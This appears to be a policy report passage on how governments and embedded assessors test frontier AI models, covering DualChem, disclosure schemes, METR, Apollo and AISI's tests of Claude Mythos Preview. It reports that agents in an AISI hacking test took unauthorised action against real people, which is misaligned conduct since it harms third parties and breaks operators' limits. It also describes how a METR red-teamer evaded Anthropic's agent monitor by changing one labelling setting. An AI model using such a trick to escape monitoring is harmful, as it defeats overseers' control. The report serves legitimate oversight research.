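Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said that the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). CAISSI and other government experts then advised on the scope and the categories of question. Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026).

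Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks alone and 48% with help from an AI model. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice would gain. However, these participants already knew some chemistry, so a novice might gain more or less than they did.

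If the participants and the models faced comparable questions, participants using AI scored slightly lower than the average model did alone, and much lower than the best one. The participants may have used a weaker model or rejected some of its correct answers. Someone who used the best model well could probably have scored higher, so the 48% probably understates what AI can add.

Scale has kept DualChem's questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Fenkell argued that governments need their own tests for this reason. But DualChem may not be the government's own in practice. In its announcement, Scale didn't say whether CAISI has the answers or could run the test without Scale's help. If it couldn't, officials would depend on the company to test each new model. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement with the center. There is no sign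 that Meta influenced DualChem, but a government relying on the test should find out whether any developer can see the questions.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

None of these arrangements specifies whom a developer should tell when it finds a dangerous capability in an AI system. In June 2024 a group of researchers proposed a system for reporting such findings, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They developed it through interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities.

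The idea comes from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell the maker privately so it can fix the flaw before criminals hear about it. Under the proposal, a developer, hired tester or independent researcher who found a dangerous capability would tell a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious the report was and pass it to whoever could respond, such as the cybersecurity agency CISA, other developers or companies that make DNA to order.

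In one of the researchers' scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, which confirms the result. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws before a hostile country has a similar model. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, but the company decided who got access.

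The researchers found four gaps in the arrangements of the time:

- **Evaluation.** Experts doubted that existing tests could detect the capabilities they worried about, and a test built for one company's model might not work on another's.
- **Reporting.** Companies feared that officials would leak their secrets. Testers also faced legal risks, since someone who got a model to infer classified nuclear information might be committing a crime.
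- **Coordination.** No single US office collected and passed on such reports. The Commerce Department received some through its compulsory survey, but wasn't set up to share them widely with other agencies.
- **Defence.** Existing agencies could take on biological or cyber threats, but none was clearly responsible for a model that deceives people or acts on its own.

Many of the experts also thought definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company unsure what counted might report too little, for fear that legal protections wouldn't apply, or might report everything to avoid liability, which would swamp the coordinator.

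Some of this has improved. The Forum's members began sharing information nine months later, and California now protects some whistleblowers. But neither change created a central coordinator, and a coordinator would still depend on voluntary reports, so the researchers also wanted Congress to strengthen compulsory reporting.

### Who sets the measures

Members of a voluntary group choose what to share with it. In a group with nearly 300 members, officials can't learn much from one company's silence, because the company may have nothing relevant to say. They also can't assume that a subject is unimportant just because no member has raised it.

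Groups that need broad agreement also tend to publish statements that nobody objects to. After describing its three kinds of assessment, the Forum adds that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". The rapid change in the science is a reasonable excuse for such a broad statement, but no member would have to change its tests to comply with it.

A more serious worry is that large developers will write the standards that governments later use to judge them. The Forum's report is based mainly on its own members' practices. One of NIST's task groups drafts standards for testing AI and passes them to a standard-setting process led by the private sector. Companies may soon have a more formal role. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that under a White House accord with six developers, the Director of National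 Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Competition gives some protection, because each company has a reason to object to tests that favour a rival, but they would all benefit from tests that every company can pass.

Defenders of these partnerships reply that no government could build the tests alone. Developers know how to get the best performance from their models, and officials know about weapons and threats that companies may not be allowed to study. Fenkell described the partnership with CAISSI similarly, saying that Scale could build good tests and that the government had expertise on the risks and could bring people together. This argument is strong for a center with about $10 million a year but weaker for AISI, which has far more money and builds many of its own tests. NIST is also trying to depend less on others. *NIST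 unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A government can accept help with writing a test and still keep the questions, run the test itself and decide what counts as a dangerous score.

There is almost no measured evidence of how accurate consortia's information has been. Measuring it would require comparing a dated record of what members told officials with what the models turned out to do. Neither NIST nor the Forum has published such a record. DualChem would be easier to check, because researchers could test whether the models that score highest on its questions also help people most with harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills.

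## Seconded staff, hired experts and embedded assessors

In a consortium, each developer chooses which findings to share. Someone who has worked inside the company may know what it left out, along with much that nobody wrote down, such as how long engineers usually work on a low test score before they accept it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this unwritten knowledge tacit. Its examples include how engineers improve an agent's performance and where they think existing systems are weak. Both would help a government tester, who has to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model and decide what to ask its developer.

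In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to get around the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting altered the label, so the monitor no longer covered the agent's work. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An official who had read an accurate description of the monitor would have had no particular reason to ask about labels.

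This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models and tools. Former employees also usually have a duty of confidentiality to their old employer. They can use their general testing skills in a new job, but they can't freely share an unreleased model's test scores.

### Who pays and who decides

Governments can gain access to such people in several ways, which differ mainly in who pays them and whom they answer to.

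In a secondment, an employer lends a worker to another organization for a fixed period. If a company in NIST's consortium lent someone to the agency, the company would keep paying that person's salary. The government would get up-to-date knowledge for free, but from someone who expects to return to the company and has little reason to embarrass it.

A permanent hire works for the government alone. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, now heads AI safety at CAISI, and Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to AISI. Such hires have less reason to please their old employer, especially if they have sold any shares they held in it, but they no longer see its newest models.

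A part-time adviser keeps other work and interests, so the terms of the appointment have to specify which subjects are off limits. The best-documented case is that of Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister who took a job at the AI company Anthropic.

Embedded assessors work inside the developer but remain employees of an outside organisation. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI, which provides computing power, devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each assessor and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

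### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly in part because the administration disliked Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall took over, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported, but by November the centre had no permanent leader.

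Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the same month. Burns probably understood Anthropic's testing better than almost any other official, but he would have had to judge the work of recent colleagues. The usual remedy is to keep an official out of decisions about a former employer. That would have been awkward because Anthropic's models were among the most important for the centre to assess. His removal may also have discouraged other researchers from leaving a developer for the government, since they could lose their government job because of where they had worked before.

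According to Transformer, CAISI still has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's restrictions took it offline, but their results had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others close to the president had more influence. Nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to the centre, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

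In Britain, the experts are closer to the people who make decisions. In September 2025 AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ as its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser and can report a worrying test result to the prime minister directly. The disadvantage is that Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, has a large say in what the prime minister hears about the company. AISI has published unflattering results about OpenAI, including Astra's attacks on forbidden targets, and this is some evidence against favouritism, but outsiders can't see the private advice.

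### A former prime minister at Anthropic

People who move from government to a developer know which evidence persuades ministers and which officials to call. The developer could use this knowledge to decide how to present its own findings.

Sunak announced AISI's creation while he was prime minister. In 2025 he asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on new jobs, about a paid, part-time role as a senior adviser to Anthropic. He told the committee that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded, and that he would have no contact with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf.

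ACOBA concluded in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that people could not reasonably see the job as a reward for anything he had done in office. He had met Anthropic once, at a round table with other companies, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to the firm. The committee was more worried about his inside knowledge and contacts. It thought that 14 months out of office and a change of government had made much of his information less useful, though it couldn't show that all of it was obsolete.

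For two years after he left office, until July 2026, the committee's conditions barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, initiating contact with it on the company's behalf, or advising on bids for government work. During that time, he also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. The ban on using privileged information has no end date.

Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing, but the committee relied largely on the company and Sunak to follow them. The committee could also look only for decisions that had favoured Anthropic. If officials treat a company leniently because they hope to work there, they may leave no record of it.

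### Outside evaluators at a desk inside

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

METR had already tried this at both companies. After its work on Anthropic's monitors, it joined Redwood Research, another safety group, at OpenAI in July and August to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits when early drafts of their report raised questions. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data and request a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not query the model involved. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

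On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first lasting arrangement. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also wanted evaluators to own no shares in the company they examine.

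The most important change was that Anthropic gave up its veto, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the earlier terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked that METR review altogether. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted it, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a series of such reviews could not have reassured readers much, because they would never have seen any that Anthropic had blocked.

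OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and probably to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

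| Assessment | People and time | What the developer can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Six days on site | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Some sensitive information, but not the whole report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI or other evidence confirms it |
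| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for such delays and for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Four months is a great improvement on the three days Apollo had with Astra before its release, but Transluce says its access is still not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with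 employees it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's work looked a lot like contracting, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

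Most of this work is about whether models misbehave, and it helps only indirectly in judging what they can do. For example, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, officials would have a reason to doubt low scores on OpenAI's tests of dangerous skills. METR's autumn assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the clearest example so far of a high-access review that measured capability directly.

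### What the assessors may publish

Anthropic's heavy redactions of that assessment started the sharpest argument about what assessors may publish. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Brinsa complained that the public had received a verdict without the evidence.

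Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is plausible, since a good explanation of how AI speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same. But this worry also means the public may see less evidence as the findings become more important. Amodei has proposed that developers be allowed to redact material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or a security risk, but not to redact a finding because it is unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material could still cover nearly everything about a new capability.

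OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff is a bigger obstacle. If an engineer tells Apollo that an unreleased model did something unexpected in training, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but learning what staff know and haven't written down is one of the main reasons to put assessors inside a company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might still not know what was left out.

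Developers also worry about legal risk. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that lets assessors write down its failures may be creating evidence for a lawsuit, while a rival that admits no assessors avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with narrow rights to redact. They also discuss letting a developer withdraw before publication, which might persuade more companies to take part but would bring back the problem with vetoes.

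### How the findings reach governments

The assessors' agreements are with the companies, so governments mostly see what the public sees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used AI. Each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public facts METR could publish. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is also the highest body to which it can take complaints.

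Assessors also talk to officials directly. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony in September 2026, and Apollo's chief executive has also testified there. METR works with AISI and gives the EU AI Office technical help. But METR's internal rules limit what its advisers can pass on. It has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026), and only the researchers directly involved may know about a developer's non-public models, which they discuss by codename. So a METR employee who advises a government may know nothing about the model a colleague is testing.

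Some laws could give governments more direct access to outside assessors' findings. The model reports sent to the EU's AI Office already include any reports from outside evaluators, though perhaps not for purely internal models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could use an assessment as evidence in its confidential summaries to California. They also note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

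Charnock and colleagues propose that, in the most serious cases, assessors send a government body a largely unredacted report when a developer has failed to deal with a danger. The assessment agreement would name the recipient and set the threshold for reporting in advance. Reporting to a government would answer much of Anthropic's objection to publication, because a government can read about a new research method without becoming a competitor, if it can keep the method secret.

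### Influence without lobbying

People who move between governments and developers can bring the industry's assumptions with them as well as its knowledge. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about US "regulatory capture", where an industry bends regulation toward its own interests at the public's expense. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, nine described companies managing the information policymakers receive, and seven described the industry's status swaying officials.

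These numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each kind of influence, so they don't measure how strong it was or whether it changed any decision. The sample was also small, and the interviews took place before most of the arrangements described here existed. But the last finding suggests that staff at any institute that recruits heavily from developers may come to share the industry's view of which dangers matter, even if nobody lobbies them.

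Gyges (2026) makes a similar argument about assessors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

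METR's record is better than this suggests. It found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring and published its doubts about the company's early warning threshold. But it judged the overall risk low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it told the company to stop. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but American bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be there.

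Charnock and colleagues recommend several protections for assessors' independence, borrowed from older industries:

- Rotation moves assessors on before they become too friendly with the people they examine. Each newcomer then has to learn the company's systems again, and there are few qualified people. Colleagues who don't work at the developer could review the findings instead.
- A cooling-off period stops an assessor from going straight to a job at the developer or a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised.
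- Assessors disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, so that readers can take them into account. Charnock and colleagues oppose excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few experts would remain.

How assessors are paid is a separate problem. METR is funded by donations and Transluce isn't charging OpenAI, so neither depends on fees from the companies it assesses. But developers also give METR free access to their models, and an assessor that loses access can't do the work. Anthropic and OpenAI also still choose their assessors, which the plants in the Gujarat trial were no longer allowed to do.

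## How a government institute tests a model

Embedded assessors can publish only what their agreement with the developer allows. A government institute can choose its own questions, draw on secret information about criminals and hostile states, and take its results straight to ministers. By February 2024, Britain's AISI was testing models before their release, and it described its procedure that October in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

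### Before the model arrives

AISI needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that two leading developers might stop giving it. When a developer agrees, both sides have secrets to protect. AISI gives each company and each test its own code name, and only staff on a list can see the details. It also wants guarantees that the developer won't log its questions, because a developer that kept them could train its next model on the answers, which would ruin the test.

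The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for the version that the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. AISI also wants to be able to train the model further, talk regularly to the developer's testers and see their results. If AISI's agent does far worse than the developer's on similar tasks, the fault may lie in AISI's software. Because a model may be ready only days before its release, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version. It is still unclear how similar the two versions need to be.

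The testers also have to decide which harm they are worried about. They map the path from a model's skills to that harm and ask which obstacles the model could remove for a particular kind of attacker. If they are worried about a beginner, they should ask the model what a beginner would ask, perhaps using questions copied from recorded conversations. Government experts can help with this work. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. The tasks have to cover the whole path, because AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between types of hacking.

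A good task also gives partial credit. If every model fails a test outright, officials can't tell whether the next model will pass it or whether they have years to prepare. AISI therefore divides hard tasks into stages and records how far each model gets.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Answering 45% of the questions on a test correctly is impressive if specialists manage 38%, but not if they manage 90%. The human score depends on who the people are, how long they have, whether they can search the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard.

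Before AISI gets the model, it writes down its methods, its planned analysis and a draft of the report, including the kind of headline claim it expects to make. This saves time and makes it harder for testers to pick out the most striking result afterwards. The testers don't settle the exact instructions they will give the model in advance, because they can only tune those once they have access.

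### Running the test and scoring it

AISI's 2024 plan has three tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggest that a model has improved in a worrying area, AISI spends another week or two on tuning, expert testing and a closer look at individual successes and failures. A large improvement leads to several weeks of work, which can include experiments with human volunteers. The plan saves effort, but if the quick tests miss a skill, AISI won't start the longer ones. AISI listed this risk among its open questions.

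The testers put more effort into elicitation if the attacker they have in mind would be skilled and well funded. They also have to set a computing budget, which developers and testers usually count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent with more tokens can try more approaches before it has to stop. A summer 2026 summary in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the budget changed how capable models appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used similar budgets.

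Scoring is easy when the agent has to find a hidden flag, although testers still need to check that it didn't cheat. Written answers are harder to score. AISI has experts write a marking scheme, uses another AI model to apply it to thousands of answers, and compares that model's marks with those of human experts.

Long tasks are expensive to repeat, so chance can also affect the results. If a model can complete an attack one time in 20, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. In 2026 AISI released a tool that keeps repeating a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise or stable.

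AISI aims to report to the developer before release, while there is still time to strengthen the safeguards. The developer can point out mistakes, such as a setting that weakens the model. It could also press for gentler wording, which the testers can resist more easily if they decided in advance what form their claims would take. AISI shares enough for the company to trust and use the results, but tries not to reveal its full method. It doesn't certify models as safe, because in 2024 it thought the science was too immature for that.

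### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos before its release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI published its findings on the model's hacking skills on 13 April, six days after Anthropic announced it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began with capture-the-flag tasks, each of which tests a particular skill. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

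Real attacks require an intruder to combine many such skills, so AISI had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

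Mythos's average includes three complete attempts, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Mythos often got stuck about as far into the attack as Opus 4.6 did, but when it didn't, it could finish. A government that looked only at the averages would have seen a moderate improvement and missed the more important change, that a model could now carry out the whole attack alone.

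With ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%. Even 7% would matter to a defender, because an attacker can try more than once. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success, though a real company might notice the first attempt and shut the intruder out. AISI's budget was 100 million tokens, and The Decoder noted that performance kept improving up to that limit, so someone who paid for more computing could probably have done better.

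In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same network and on a second one called "Cooling Tower". Anthropic had also given this version to its partners. Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Between the earlier test and this one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the simulations.

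| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | At least once | Never |
| Newer Mythos Preview, tested in May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of progress, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large by chance more than a third of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

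By then the tests were becoming too easy. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the latest models had saturated AISI's test environment and departed so sharply from earlier trends that forecasts had become unreliable. Once models complete every simulation, the institute has to build harder ones to measure further improvement.

AISI's tests supported Anthropic's general claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. They did not check Anthropic's most dramatic claim, that Mythos could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in real software, or show that it could defeat a company whose security staff were trying to stop it. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* cautioned that the three successes told "only part of the story" because of the test environment.

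Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, they pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. That is a fair argument against treating Mythos as unique. It is a weaker argument against AISI's results, because AISI measured what a model could do for a capable user, and the damage also depends on how many people try and how well their targets defend themselves.

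### The open letter to businesses

Two days after AISI published its findings, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to British business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said AISI had found Mythos substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before. They added that AISI judged the capabilities of frontier models to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously.

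If models can complete tasks that take a human expert one hour, then a year later they will manage tasks of nearly three hours if that length doubles every eight months, or eight hours if it doubles every four months.

However, AISI was measuring something narrower than "capabilities". Its May summary describes the length of the tasks that models can complete by themselves in "our narrow cyber suite". A business leader could easily have read the ministers' sentence as a claim about AI in general. The ministers also left out the success rate and the fact that the attacks took place in a simulation.

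These omissions probably did little harm, because the advice didn't depend on the exact figures. Kendall and Jarvis asked company boards to discuss cyber security regularly, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings. They acknowledged that businesses should take the same precautions against ordinary attacks. The test gave them a reason to press the point now, without relying on the claims of a company that was selling a model. They also predicted that other companies would soon have similar models, and this came true within weeks with GPT-5.5.

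### Testing for biological and chemical weapons

AISI can let a model carry out an entire cyberattack because the network is simulated. It can't ask volunteers to try to make a pathogen, so its testers have to infer that danger from safer tasks.

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private question sets, one on biology and one on chemistry, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts score 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. In 2024, AISI first tested a model that outscored the biology experts. By December 2025, the best models were far ahead of those experts, and their chemistry scores were catching up fast.

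But a model that can answer more biology questions than a biologist may not be much help to a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow the answer. To find out whether the model helps beginners, testers can run an "uplift" study, similar to the Frontier Model Forum's threat simulations. In an uplift study, volunteers attempt a harmless task, some with the model and others with only ordinary tools, such as an internet search.

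Studies that compare people working with and without AI need many participants. Suppose that 8 of 40 volunteers complete a task without AI and 14 of another 40 complete it with AI. The success rate is 20% in the first group and 35% in the second, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Testers would need roughly 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Few developers would delay a release long enough to recruit and supervise that many people.

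AISI therefore uses these studies mainly to interpret its quicker tests. If volunteers begin to benefit from models that score above a certain level on the automated questions, testers can watch for new models that reach that level. This works only as long as the scores continue to track how much models help volunteers. A new model might explain biology much better to beginners without knowing more of it, and its score would barely change.

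The testers also have to show, with help from outside specialists, that the harmless task resembles the dangerous one closely enough. Even if volunteers in a well-run study learn to grow a harmless microbe, a sceptic can reply that a dangerous one is much harder to obtain, grow or spread, and nobody can run the real experiment to settle the question.

AISI has also begun to test whether agents can get around restrictions on specialised tools. In October 2026 it released a study of whether coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can do this reliably, keeping the original tools away from the public will offer less protection.

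### Two years of tests in one report

A single evaluation measures what a model can do at one point in time. In December 2025, AISI combined two years of evaluations in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which included the findings on biology and chemistry. At the time, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months.

The report also found early signs of skills that would help a model act independently of people, but only in controlled experiments. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model in AISI's tests had behaved harmfully or spontaneously. But in the summer of 2026, agents in one of AISI's routine hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

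In the same announcement, AISI's Jade Leung called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body of how quickly frontier AI was advancing. She helps run the institute, so her verdict isn't neutral, but the report adds things that system cards can't. AISI chose the tests and gave them to models from competing developers, so no company could leave out tests it did badly on or switch to an easier set the following year. The science questions were also private, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. Wan and colleagues had found that no developer adequately disclosed overlap between its own tests and its training data.

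The report is a less independent guide to models that developers keep for themselves, because its trends cover only the frontier models that developers have let AISI examine.

### What the Americans do differently

The British and American institutes have often worked together. They jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American ones.

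CAISI's parent agency, NIST, sets standards, and the evaluation platform that it unveiled in July 2026 reflects this. The platform's exclusive data has the same advantage as AISI's private questions, and its grades should make it easy to compare many models on the same scale. But a grade alone doesn't measure how much a model would help a particular attacker, which is the question AISI's method starts from. Officials could use common grades to see which models have improved, and studies of particular threats to judge whether the improvement is dangerous.

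The American centre has also relied more on a private company for at least one test, Scale AI's DualChem.

AISI publishes its testing software and many of its methods but keeps the most sensitive questions private. Outsiders can see less of how American officials reach their judgments. The White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in summer 2026 but decided not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). This secrecy makes it harder for developers to prepare for the tests and prevents independent researchers from pointing out that a test is too easy or that a threshold is set at the wrong level.

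### A letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of their letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the government published it that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

Some of what they told him came from AISI's own measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every eight months, that this doubling time had fallen to under five months by February, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster. Ministers had described the same trend to businesses in April.

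De Zoete and Burnikell's main warning was about the use of AI to develop AI, which AISI is less able to measure. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

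AISI can test how well a model does research tasks, but only the developers have full records of how they use AI in their own work. The directors probably relied in part on what companies and their assessors had disclosed about that use, so their agreement with the companies' public statements shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation.

The directors' caution partly disappeared as the message spread. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributes to AISI's letter the statement that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne, the MP who had asked the question, published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words follow the quotation and are the prime minister's own comment. The passage he had just read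 out was much less definite.

Burnham also drew on sources other than AISI. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote to him, and he told the committee that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene. He also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports came from public bodies and private companies, so they are a separate source from AISI's tests and the developers' opinions. The number of reports may have risen partly because victims had become more likely to suspect AI.

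The letter quickly led to action at the top of government. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also called for countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

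## What government tests miss

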